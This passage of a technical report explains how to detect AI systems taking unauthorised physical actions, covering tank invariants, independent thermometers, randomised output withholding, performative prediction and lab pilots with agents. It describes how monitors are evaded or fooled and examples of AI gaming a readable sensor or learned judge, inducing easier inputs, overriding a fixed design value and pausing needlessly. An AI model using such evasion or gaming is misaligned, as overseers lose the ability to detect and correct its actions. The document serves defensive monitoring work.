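The waiting times in the table are optimistic, because real residuals aren't independent. If the model underestimates the sun's effect, every residual on a bright afternoon will be too high, and the sum will rise just as it would after an unauthorised change.

A detector can raise far more false alarms on new data than on the data used to set it up. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared five detectors on recordings from three industrial testbeds, including SWaT, a working water treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design uses for research. They set each detector's alarm limit so that 1% of the normal readings in the training data exceeded it. On later SWaT recordings, four of the detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of normal readings, while the fifth flagged 1.3%. The measurements don't identify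 the physical cause, but an operator would soon ignore an alarm that went off most of the time.

One remedy is to refit the detector's reference (the statistical description of normal residuals) to recent data, but this can also make detection worse. Shi and colleagues measured the effect with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On WADI, a water distribution testbed, refitting raised the AUC of three detectors by 0.20 to 0.34. On SWaT, it lowered the AUC of the one well-calibrated detector from 0.89 to 0.52.

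Refitting can hurt detection because the recent data may include the event the monitor is supposed to find. One attack in the SWaT recordings lasts ten hours, so a detector that learns from the last twelve hours can absorb part of it as normal. Pausing the updates while alarms were frequent helped some detectors but not others. Shi and colleagues got the highest average AUC, 0.81, when they refitted only the detectors whose residuals had stayed high for most of the recording. Refitting all of them gave 0.76, and refitting none gave 0.75. They chose which detectors to refit after the recordings were complete, so a live monitor might do worse.

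A greenhouse model has to follow the seasons, but if it learns every night from the previous few weeks, it will eventually learn the AI's raised setpoint too. The grower could refit it using only data from nights he has checked, and keep last year's version for comparison.

### Movements, meters and tanks

Other checks compare one part of the installation with another, and some need little more than a switch. A contact on the roof vent can record when the vent opens, and a current sensor on the heater's cable can show when the heater runs. If the vent opens and the controller's log contains no matching command, someone should find out why. The comparison has to allow for slow motors and unsynchronized clocks, and a worker may have opened the vent by hand.

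Energy use gives another check on the logs. In the compact test greenhouse with its 100-watt heater, three logged hours of heating should use 0.3 kilowatt-hours. A meter reading of 0.5 kilowatt-hours would leave enough energy for two more hours of heating unexplained, unless another device shares the circuit. The same check works for fertiliser, carbon dioxide and anything else the grower buys by weight or volume.

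Engineers call a relationship that must hold during normal operation an invariant. Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, use invariants of two kinds. Some apply only in a particular state: if an inlet valve is open, the flow meter behind it must show a flow. Others always apply, such as the balance of water in a tank:

x(k+1) = x(k) + α(u_in(k) − u_out(k))

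In this equation, x is the water level, u_in and u_out are the inflow and outflow, and α converts a volume of water into a change in level. The monitor predicts the level and averages the size of its errors over several readings. If the average exceeds a limit found by experiment, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose a greenhouse's irrigation tank has a base of two square metres, so each litre changes the level by half a millimetre. If 10 litres a minute flow in and 4 flow out, the level should rise by 3 millimetres a minute. If it rises by only 1 millimetre, 4 litres a minute are unaccounted for. The tank may be leaking, or water may be leaving through a valve opened without authorization.

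Invariants make it hard to hide a physical change by falsifying one record. If a pump is running but the log lists it as off, the flow meter still shows water moving, while one tank empties and another fills. Adepu and Mathur point out that an attacker would have to falsify all of these readings consistently, and possibly others further along the plant.

However, an unauthorised action that is accurately recorded in the measurements, such as raising a setpoint, breaks no physical invariant, so here too the monitor needs the authorised values. In one attack on SWaT, an intruder changed the chemical dosing, and the detector caught it because the new setpoints differed from those it had stored.

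### A live test at a water treatment plant

SWaT has six treatment stages and 42 sensors and actuators. Adepu and Mathur derived their invariants from the plant's design and tested them at two events where outside teams attacked the plant. In 2017, four university teams and one industry team had time to study the plant and then two hours each to demonstrate their attacks. They tried to take over valves and pumps, change tank levels and chemical doses, or falsify data.

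The researchers ran one copy of the invariants inside the controllers, the small industrial computers that operate each stage. They ran a second copy on data from the historian, the database that stores the plant's readings. The controller copy caught 21 of the 31 attacks (68%), and the historian copy caught 24 (77%).

Both copies caught 14 of the 16 attacks on the physical process, including every attack on valves, pressure and tank levels. Each missed one attack on a pump and one on chemical dosing. The three additional attacks that the historian copy caught were on the historian's own data, which the controllers never receive. Both copies missed all four attacks on the connections that bring sensor signals to the controllers. Those attacks lasted only a few seconds, during which the controllers kept using the last values they had received. The detectors used the same old values, so they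 found nothing wrong.

The detection rate was lower than in the researchers' own earlier test, where the invariants caught 33 of 37 attacks (89%). In the first event, in 2016, they caught 10 of 18 (56%). Six of the eight missed attacks never disturbed the treatment process while the researchers were observing it. The other two involved a valve and a dosing pump that no invariant covered. The outside teams used approaches that the researchers hadn't tried, which is a good reason to distrust detection rates from people who test their own detectors.

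The results on false alarms are encouraging but less certain. After the 2017 event, Adepu and Mathur saw no false alarms during normal operation. During the events, they didn't count alarms that came during failed attacks, and some of those may have been false. One of the plant's valves sometimes opened too slowly, which could set off an alarm. The researchers don't count this as a false alarm, because something was wrong, but the detector can't distinguish a worn valve from an attack or establish that an AI was responsible.

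Other studies of SWaT show how much the results depend on the sensors and the method of counting. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit in which invariants that software had extracted from past data flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 physical attacks. They missed attacks on stages without meters and attacks that stayed within the plant's normal variation. *INVARLLM* (2024), which uses a language model to help find invariants, reports catching 29 of 36 SWaT attacks with no false alarms, although its raw output wrongly flagged 4.1% of individual normal readings. The two false-alarm figures are compatible because the study counts a stretch of alarms as false only if it overlaps no attack, so an alarm that continues after an attack has ended counts as part of the detection.

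How quickly a signal appears in physical measurements depends on the process. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports that its detector caught 97% of single-point attacks in testbed data, after an average of 12 seconds, and 92% of coordinated attacks on several points, which took longer to detect. Greenhouse air responds over minutes, and plants respond much more slowly.

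### Monitors for robots

A robot can move the wrong object without changing the temperature or the water level, so it needs other kinds of monitor. An October 2026 survey by Bin Gao and colleagues, also called *Physical AI* but separate from the Shanghai monograph, divides robot monitors into three classes, which track the system's health, the consistency and progress of its behaviour, or its predicted future.

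A health monitor on a greenhouse robot that picks ripe tomatoes would detect a camera image that was several seconds old, a joint that had lost its calibration or an overheating processor. These checks are fast and need little computation, but they can't show whether the robot is doing the right task. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that grasps the wrong cup, which may trigger no health alarm. Likewise, the tomato robot could strip the flowers from every plant while its camera and joints worked normally.

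Consistency and progress monitors track the robot's behaviour. Sentinel uses a fast statistical test to detect erratic behaviour, such as an arm whose planned movements keep changing. Because this test misses a robot that carries out the wrong plan smoothly, Sentinel also uses a model that interprets images and text to check, more slowly, whether the task is advancing. Together, the two detectors found 18% more failures than either did alone. However, the progress check depends on understanding the task and may take too long to prevent a collision. It could also approve a robot that picks all the tomatoes but moves a heater without permission along the way.

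Predictive monitors use a learned model of how the surroundings respond to the robot. They simulate the robot's next actions and raise an alarm if the likely result is a failure or an unfamiliar state. They can warn before anything has gone wrong, but they need an accurate model and enough computing time to run it. They may also miss a dangerous effect that the model doesn't represent. For example, a model that covers the arm and the plant but not the irrigation pipe behind them can't predict a burst pipe.

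All these monitors mainly detect malfunctions and failed tasks. To detect out-of-scope actions, an operator would have to add limits to the monitor, such as a list of objects the robot may touch and areas it may enter.

Using general-purpose AI models to interpret camera images isn't yet a reliable way to tell whether a physical action succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports results from FailBench, which tests whether detectors can recognise failed robot manipulations. The best of thirteen detectors based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a detector recognises and the share of successes that it accepts.

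### A sensor outside the AI's reach

Taking more readings from the same thermometer reduces only random error. With noise of 0.2 °C, the average of 100 independent readings has an error of about 0.02 °C. But if the AI or a faulty program subtracts one degree from each reading before storing it, the average will be one degree too low, however many readings the monitor takes. A second display of the same data won't reveal the error either. At SWaT, the detectors in the controllers and at the historian missed the same attacks on the sensor connections because both relied on the same outdated values.

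A battery-powered thermometer with its own memory lets the grower check the main system's readings independently. If it shows 20 °C while the main system reports 16 °C, at least one reading is misleading. The cause may be a fault, a patch of sunlight or an altered value. The grower can place the two instruments side by side for a week to see how much they normally differ, and use a third thermometer to help decide which one is wrong.

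As with the logs, the AI shouldn't be able to write to the second thermometer, and it shouldn't be able to read it either. A system that can see a measurement can learn to keep that measurement normal while the rest of the greenhouse changes. For example, an AI rewarded for a steady reading might learn to open the vent nearest the sensor, without intending to deceive anyone. Gao and colleagues describe a related problem in robotics, where a robot trained to satisfy a learned judge may learn to exploit the judge's errors, for instance by making a cup look clean without washing it. They recommend basing the final evaluation on an independent judge, different sensors or a sample of human assessments.

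*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) uses secrecy more actively. An honest actuator adds a small random signal to its commands and hides it from the suspect sensor. The signal affects the physical system, so true measurements must contain traces of it, which a sensor that invents its readings can't reproduce. In the greenhouse, the heater controller could vary its output slightly at random and then look for the same pattern in the measured temperature. The test would fail if the AI could read the random values, since it could add the expected pattern to false readings.

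Independent instruments need separate equipment as well as separate ownership of their data. Gao and colleagues warn that a shared failure in power, memory or the estimate of the robot's state can disable both a robot's control system and its safeguards. Similarly, two greenhouse thermometers on one power supply and one network gateway can stop reporting at the same time. The independent thermometer should have its own battery, its own clock and a way to send an alarm without the greenhouse network, such as a text message. It also has to measure the right thing, since a thermometer among the tomatoes won't detect that the seedlings next door are getting cold.

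## How can a monitor tell that the AI caused the change?

An independent thermometer can show that the greenhouse warmed overnight, but not what warmed it. If the heater controller logged a new setpoint from the AI's account just before the heater came on, the grower can identify the cause from the log. There may be no such entry if the AI's output reached the heater through another program, a worker or a device that keeps no log. The monitor then has to compare the AI's outputs with the temperatures over time to work out whether the outputs caused the warming.

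### Following the temperature or driving it

Suppose the AI writes an hourly forecast of a greenhouse's temperature to a shared database, and the temperature an hour later nearly always matches it. The AI may simply forecast well, or an energy-saving program may be treating the forecast as a target and heating the greenhouse to match. The forecasts and measured temperatures could correlate equally strongly in either case.

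Correlation can also be absent where causation is strong. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that holds a variable steady against a changing disturbance, much as a heater keeps the air temperature steady as the weather changes. The controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it acted on, and of −0.999 with the disturbance, which it neither measured nor affected. A good controller cancels the disturbance, so its output moves opposite to the disturbance while the controlled variable barely changes. A monitor that looked only for correlations would link the heater to the weather and miss its effect on the air temperature.

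Many methods for inferring causes from recorded data assume that a cause and its effect will correlate. Kennaway argues that none of these methods applies to control systems, and that collecting more data doesn't help. Experiments can help, though an intervention may appear to have no effect. If the grower opens a vent on a cold night and the air doesn't cool, that suggests something is heating the greenhouse to compensate.

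### Timing and transfer entropy

The order of events is the simplest passive evidence. An effect can't precede its cause, so if the air began to warm at one o'clock and the AI produced its first output at two, that output didn't start the warming, provided the clocks agree. An output that comes before the change proves little, especially if the AI is a forecasting system, which is supposed to produce its output before the event.

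In 2000, Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed a measure called transfer entropy that makes fuller use of timing. It measures how much the past of one series helps to predict the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past already reveals. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives the simplest form:

T(Y→X) = S(X(t+1) | X(t)) − S(X(t+1) | X(t), Y(t))

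Y is the suspected source, and X is the series it may affect. S is the uncertainty, in bits, about the next value of X once the monitor knows the values after the bar. If Y adds nothing to the prediction, the two terms are equal and the transfer entropy is zero.

A common cause can make transfer entropy high even when the AI has no effect. Suppose the outdoor air is either cold or mild each hour, at random and with equal probability. The AI's outdoor sensor detects the temperature at once, and the AI writes "cold" or "mild" in its forecast. If the air was cold, the room has cooled an hour later and the thermostat has the heater on. If it was mild, the heater is off. Let Y be the forecast and X the state of the heater. The heater's present state doesn't help predict its next one, so the first term is 1 bit. The forecast predicts the next state perfectly, so the second term is 0. The transfer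 entropy is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for an on-off heater, even though no person or program reads the forecast.

Including the outdoor temperature in both terms of the transfer entropy corrects for the weather and gives a conditional transfer entropy. This is zero because the outdoor temperature already predicts when the heater runs, and the forecast adds nothing. But it would also be zero if the AI switched the heater on whenever its sensor registered cold. The AI's output would then be a fixed function of the outdoor temperature, so all of the AI's effect would be counted as the weather's.

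*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that when a model's inputs fully determine its outputs, a record of inputs, outputs and outcomes is generally not enough to identify what the outputs caused. For example, if an AI never writes "mild" during a cold hour, a monitor can't tell from the record what would have happened if it had.

*Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy doesn't measure a flow of information, because it can attribute to a single source an influence that can't be localised there. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) says users should interpret it as information transfer only if the source is already known to be a causal contributor, which is what a monitor is trying to find out. Transfer entropy can still help rank the possible causes when several programs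 might have moved the heater.

### Withholding the output at random

The monitor can create the missing comparison hours itself. Before each hour, a random number generator outside the AI's reach determines whether the AI's output will leave the harness. When it doesn't, the AI keeps running and the harness logs what it would have sent. The weather won't differ systematically between the two groups of hours, because it has no influence on the draw.

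Suppose the grower runs this test for 200 hours and withholds the output in 100 of them. An independent thermometer records how far the temperature moves in each hour, up or down. The average movement is 0.3 °C when the output gets through and 0.2 °C when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C in both groups. The z-score divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.3 − 0.2) / √(0.3²/100 + 0.3²/100) ≈ 0.1 / 0.042 ≈ 2.4

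If the output had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, in about 2% of such tests. That is fairly good evidence for one greenhouse under suspicion. It is weaker if a supplier tests 50 greenhouses and reports only the most striking result, since about one in 50 would reach this level by chance. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.18 °C.

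A negative result would be less informative, because a test of this length misses a true effect of 0.1 °C about one time in three at the usual threshold of 1.96 for z. Detecting an effect half as large with the same probability takes four times as many hours.

Which of the AI's outputs the grower withholds matters as much as how often he withholds them. If the AI is allowed to advise him and he acts on the advice, withholding all the outputs will reveal an effect he authorised. He should keep receiving the advice while the test blocks only the AI's other outputs, such as its entries in the shared database. Any difference then comes from a path he hasn't approved. He can close a path he has no use for, so the test makes most sense for connections he wants to keep.

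Effects that last beyond the hour make the test less sensitive. Warm soil and walls, for example, carry heat into the next hour, which makes the two groups look more alike. Longer periods reduce this problem, and the grower can also discard the data from the first part of each period. A stored setpoint is a bigger problem because it stays in force even when the monitor blocks new messages. The monitor has to restore the agreed settings at the start of every withheld period, or the test will miss the AI's longest-lasting change.

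Measuring only temperature may also miss the AI's effect. If the AI opens a vent and the heater controller compensates, the air stays at 16 °C while fuel consumption rises. The test should also compare energy use and vent positions, and the grower should choose these measures beforehand. If he tries twenty measures afterwards, one will probably look significant by chance.

### The cost of withholding, and when it is too high

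If the AI legitimately controls the heating, the grower loses any benefit of that control during each hour he withholds its output. Withholding the output less often reduces this loss but prolongs the test. If he withholds it in only one hour in ten, he needs about 556 hours to match the precision of the first design. He then withholds the output for 56 hours instead of 100, but the test takes 23 days instead of a little over eight.

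Some output is too important to withhold for a test. If a greenhouse's heating depends on the AI, withholding its output on a frosty night could destroy the crop before the test ends. Withholding predictions can also be difficult in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that influence their own outcomes, describes hold-out sets, which are groups of people treated without regard to the model's prediction. These groups give developers unbiased data, but according to the review, they are hard to implement for models that predict hospital readmission or death.

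The grower has three safer options. He can replace the AI's output with that of a simple fallback controller and compare the two ways of heating. He can restrict the test to mild hours, although he then learns nothing about how the AI behaves in frost. Or he can let every output through but add a small random amount, perhaps up to half a degree either way, and check whether the temperature follows the random part. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find that randomness in the outputs is one of the conditions under which recorded data can identify the outputs' effect.

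Under another of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' conditions, a monitor can identify the AI's effect without intervening if the AI's outputs change in steps while the weather varies smoothly. Suppose the AI requests extra heat whenever the outdoor temperature is below 5 °C. Hours at 4.9 °C and 5.1 °C have almost the same weather, so a jump in heating between them suggests that the AI caused it, unless the thermostat switches at the same temperature. However, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the model's outputs don't change its future inputs. In a greenhouse they do, because the AI's heating today affects tomorrow's temperature readings.

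### Whether the AI has an effect

All these tests check whether the AI has an effect, not whether it adapts its behaviour to obtain that effect. A forecast can warm a greenhouse for months if a program unknown to the forecast's developers acts on it. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalises the idea mathematically.

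They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use. In ordinary machine learning, this distribution is the same whichever model is deployed. If predictions are performative, it changes with the model. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that it helps to bring about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a data point and ℓ is the error on it. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data from its own deployment produces the same model.

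Once its forecasts have stabilized, a model that affects the temperature can look like one that only predicts it perfectly. Suppose the greenhouse would cool to 13 °C every night without heating, and the energy-saving program adds half a degree for each degree the forecast is below 16 °C. A forecast of 13 °C leads to a temperature of 14.5 °C. The supplier retrains the model on that result, so the next forecast is 14.5 °C, which leads to a temperature of 13.75 °C. After a few more rounds, both forecast and temperature settle at 14 °C. The forecast is then exactly right every night, but it also causes the heating that keeps the greenhouse a degree warmer than it would otherwise be.

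Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem is that retraining converges to a single stable model, as it does here, if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error in the greenhouse example, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5. If the program added a full degree for each missing degree, ε would be 1 and the forecasts would alternate between 13 and 16 °C forever. Someone might investigate such a swing, but the stable case leaves no sign in the forecast errors.

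The theory has two limits for a monitor. It assumes that a model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed, which is false in a greenhouse because the seasons also change the distribution. It also compares deployed models only with each other, not with having no model at all. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) addresses the second limit by defining a deployment effect, the difference between having the system on and off. In the stable greenhouse, the deployment effect is 1 °C, and the withholding test could detect it. Later work on statistics for performative models, such as *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), mostly helps to estimate the stable model, so it is less useful to a monitor.

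Research on testing for performativity is more recent. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) developed what they describe as the first detector that separates changes caused by a model from other changes in its data. Ordinary drift detectors show only that the data has changed. The new detector temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an artificial pattern. This pattern assigns one label to some regions of the data and the opposite label to others, then swaps the labels after a fixed number of cases. If cases become more or less common according to the label they receive, the predictions are influencing the data.

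In simulations of 100,000 cases each, the detector found strong effects reliably and coped with most unrelated drift. When predictions had no effect, it still raised an alarm in up to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues regard this as low, but they set the significance level at 1%, so the real false-alarm rate can be much higher than the chosen level. The detector also worked less well when the model had already pushed the data into a stable state, so they advise testing early. They found no real data with known performative drift, so they added simulated effects to existing datasets.

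Swapping the labels at fixed intervals is also risky in a greenhouse, because if they change every twelve hours, the difference between day and night may look like an effect of the AI. Drawing each period at random avoids this.

### Whether the AI adapts to get the effect

A model can predict more accurately by using its own influence on the outcome. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias grows with the prediction. With a natural bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.1, repeated retraining settles on an estimated bias of about 0.22. Error is lowest at an estimate of 0.25, because overstating the bias makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for this effect, but other training methods might find the lower-error estimate.

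In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied which methods lead an algorithm to learn to change its own inputs in ways that improve its score. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The algorithm has an incentive to cause such a shift if the shift would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm wouldn't learn to exploit it even with ample training, and revealed if it would.

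In one test, Krueger and colleagues had a learner predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is always zero. However, predicting above 0.5 for one number removes the variation in the other at the next step, which makes it easier to predict. Learners with ordinary training almost never used this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned the trick, although the error measure was the same. The selection step favoured learners whose earlier predictions had made their later task easier.

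If a greenhouse supplier runs twenty versions of a forecasting model in twenty greenhouses and keeps copying the most accurate, it may accidentally favour versions that make the climate steadier and therefore easier to forecast. Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the models between environments, so that none benefits from the changes it makes. Rotation largely removed the behaviour in their simple tests but worked poorly in a simulated news recommender.

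These experiments used small models in artificial settings designed to let them cause a shift. They show that a training method can reveal such an incentive, but not how often commercial systems exploit one. The absence of the behaviour also does not prove that the incentive is hidden, because a learner may be too weak to exploit it. In the news simulation, the extra shift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy.

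*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that doesn't depend on the training method. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if those actions had different consequences. Its main example is a mouse on an icy strip with cheese at one end. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gives the mouse a 70% chance of the cheese and choosing left gives it 30%. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts choosing left, which shows that it had been choosing right because of the cheese.

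An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat will keep switching it on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most trained AI policies the same way, because a frozen policy no longer adapts. A language-model agent is harder to classify because it can change its behaviour in response to new readings even when its parameters are frozen. The agent in *Narrow and Deep* did this when it learned its limits from refusals.

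The grower could apply the test in a spare greenhouse with no crop by reversing the effect of the AI's output, so that a higher number produces cooler air. If the AI begins to send lower numbers after seeing the results for several days, it is adapting to keep the air warm. A second experiment can show whether warmth is the goal or only a means. If the AI uses warmth to speed up flowering, it should stop adapting once it learns that temperature no longer affects the flowers.

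Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify the decisions and goals in a system, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must respond optimally to each change, and the experimenter must be able to alter every relevant mechanism in a way the agents can notice. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Leaving out the flowers would make temperature look like the final goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the yes-or-no verdict and proposes a continuous measure, which seems better suited to systems that adapt only partly or slowly.

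### What an alarm has to establish

A warning system has to establish that the AI has an effect outside its scope before it reports an out-of-scope action. It doesn't have to show that the AI adapts to obtain that effect, because the definition of out-of-scope action doesn't mention motive. Adaptation also isn't suspicious in itself, since a good climate controller adapts whenever a heater weakens or a vent sticks.

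Evidence that the AI is adapting matters more for deciding how to respond. If the AI warms the greenhouse only because another program reads its forecast, disconnecting that program should end the effect. If the AI adapts its behavior to keep the air warm, it may find another way to do so after the grower blocks the first, so the grower should check everything the AI can reach before letting it run again.

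Evidence that the AI caused a change can arrive in stages. A residual that coincides with unusual output from the AI is reason to ask the grower to look, but not yet enough to blame the AI. A matching entry in the heater controller's log can establish the cause within minutes, while a withholding test may take a week or more. If the crop can't wait that long, the grower should switch to the fallback controller on suspicion alone and investigate afterwards.

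## What is different in laboratories, patients and other living systems?

If a grower becomes suspicious of his AI, he can switch to a fallback controller, and the greenhouse air will soon return to its old temperature. A cell culture or a patient may not recover so easily. AI agents already run instruments that handle proteins, cells and other laboratory samples, and algorithms already control insulin delivery to patients.

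### How agents reach the instruments

Most laboratory instruments have their own software and don't communicate with each other, so specialists can spend months connecting them. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification that lets AI agents operate physical devices. The standard began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. According to Fortune (2026), a "handful" of laboratories and manufacturers got early access during development.

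The central part is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. Its two basic operations are reads, which return a measurement such as an incubator's temperature, and writes, which change something such as the incubator's setpoint. The greenhouse rule, which flags the first write from a read-only system, therefore works here too.

The driver also generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives a robot arm's speed and angles as examples of such limits. Users supply the information in ordinary language, by writing it themselves or by answering an AI agent's questions. Like the filter in the ion-trap laboratory, the driver can't detect an incorrect limit, so someone should check the file against the manual. Each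 study also needs its own limits, narrower than the device's, because an incubator may run safely at 39 °C when the experiment requires 37 °C.

An agent can send commands through the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting models to tools), through a command line, or in code files. Code files are the hardest to monitor through the agent's own records, because the agent can combine commands for several devices in a script that then runs without further reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly moved a laser beam slightly and checked the result with a camera, then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. The reasoning text may explain how the agent developed such a script, but it won't cover later runs. However, people can read a fixed script before it runs and check each run against it.

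Outsiders can't yet test what the driver enforces. *Model Hardware Standard*, a blog post by the technology company noze, reports that as of 29 August 2026 the specification had no public text and no written security model.

### What the first pilots measured

The pilot with the most data took place at QuEra (2026), which builds quantum computers that use lasers to control atoms. If a laser drifts too far from its frequency, the machine stops until an expert retunes the laser, which takes five to ten minutes. Claude experimented on a dedicated test rig and wrote a program to retune the laser automatically. According to noze, four instances of Claude shared the work. One proposed a change, one wrote it into the program, one ran the program on the laser and one read the log.

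The engineers then tested the finished program without an agent, in 700 trials with seven types of induced fault. It recovered the laser in 695 trials and never falsely reported success. Most recoveries took less than six seconds. QuEra attributes the five failures to a condition of the test rig.

QuEra also states that engineers reviewed every step. But the agents worked through hundreds of cycles unattended overnight, so the engineers must have reviewed many steps afterwards. Later review is reasonable on a test rig, where a bad step may waste only some laser time, but it is too late for a sample that a bad step can destroy. The agents often stopped to wait for approval before actions they judged even slightly risky, and some experiments stood idle all night. The team preferred too much caution to too little. With living samples, pausing is also risky, because the cells keep growing while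 the agent waits.

Claude also tuned 12 settings that control how steadily the laser holds its frequency. noze reports that the remaining error fell from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts on the measure Claude was optimising, while QuEra reports a fivefold reduction in noise. A specialist then retuned the laser from scratch without seeing Claude's settings. When the team compared the two on an instrument that Claude couldn't influence, Claude's result matched the specialist's. The specialist may have done better on his second attempt than on his first, but the comparison still shows why a large gain on the measure an agent is optimising needs an independent check.

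Carnegie Mellon University researchers tested how a laboratory system with an AI agent responded when equipment wasn't ready. The system combined a liquid handler (a machine that pipettes), a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections*, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six runs before anything moved.

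This result is encouraging, but even if the six faults were a random sample, six successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%. More importantly, none of the tests checked whether the system would block a valid command for an experiment that nobody had requested.

In the same pilot, the agent did something that could look out of scope. It was measuring how a response changed with the concentration of a substance, and the first plate gave a poor result because the highest concentrations saturated the measurement. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration, ran a new plate and accepted the result without human involvement. This was in scope only if the researchers had authorised repeats, so an agent's instructions should state how many repeats it may run and which settings it may change between them.

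### When a retry makes the fault worse

The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate a standard test for the amount of protein in a sample. Claude had to find suitable pipetting speeds, and settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and about 10 for a viscous protein solution. The company's experts considered these speeds reasonable. Claude also recovered from some errors, such as failing to pick up a pipette tip, without help.

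Bubbles caused more trouble. They make the machine draw up the wrong volume, interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface and spoil the optical measurement. According to R&D World, Claude mistook the resulting errors for software failures. It changed the settings and tried again in the same well, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers had to explain the cause and tell it to use a clean well and mix less. It followed this advice for the rest of the run.

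The agent was authorised to pipette these samples, so this was bad control within its scope. A monitor should still catch it. The first signal would have been a series of commands to the same well, each with different settings and each followed by an error. A software fault could produce the same pattern, but it would leave the liquid unchanged, so readings of the liquid's surface should scatter about equally in every attempt. If the scatter grows from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.8 millimetres, the attempts are probably disturbing the liquid. A camera could also show the foam. A laboratory with neither surface readings nor a camera could require the agent to stop and ask for help after two failed attempts on the same sample.

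In a pilot at Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube held by a robot arm. The system searched the laboratory for other connected devices and sent staff a message proposing to spin the tube gently in a centrifuge. If it had used the centrifuge without asking, the device log could have shown an unplanned step.

### What GPT-5 chose and what people checked

In a self-driving laboratory, software uses the results of each experiment to choose the next one, and automated instruments carry it out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes such a system, which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks built using Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. The companies set the goal of making a test protein more cheaply in a mixture that contains the working parts of bacteria but no living cells.

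In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a lab where GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for protein-producing mixtures. Robots filled 384-well plates with the mixtures, incubated them and measured the protein, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. They report testing more than 36,000 mixtures on over 580 plates in six months. The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published result.

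Ginkgo Bioworks described the work as having "minimal human involvement", but people made many of the decisions. They wrote all the protocols the machines followed, prepared and loaded the reagents, and improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. When GPT-5 suggested new reagents, staff decided which to buy. From the fourth round, they also gave it internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best result. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) therefore cautions against crediting the AI with all the gains. This division of labour is useful for monitoring because GPT-5 couldn't add a reagent or rewrite a protocol without a person noticing.

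Before any design ran, a validation program checked its plate layout, controls, reagents and volumes against fixed rules. Because some designs failed, the team generated twice as many as it needed. The researchers still found fundamental flaws in two of 480 plates after the machines had run them.

In one flawed design, GPT-5 made room for other ingredients by changing the volume of a base buffer that should have stayed at 2 microlitres. The design kept to the limit of 20 microlitres per well, but the actual mixtures exceeded it, apparently because the dispenser still added the standard amount of buffer. In the other design, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well, so the plate produced no protein.

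Smith and colleagues discuss both cases as hallucinations. The first also comes close to an out-of-scope physical action, because the model's design overrode a value the operators had fixed and the wells received too much liquid. The team updated its validation program to block the same error. Weighing the plate could provide a check that doesn't depend on the design file, since one extra microlitre in each of 300 wells adds about 0.3 grams.

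### Why living systems are harder to watch

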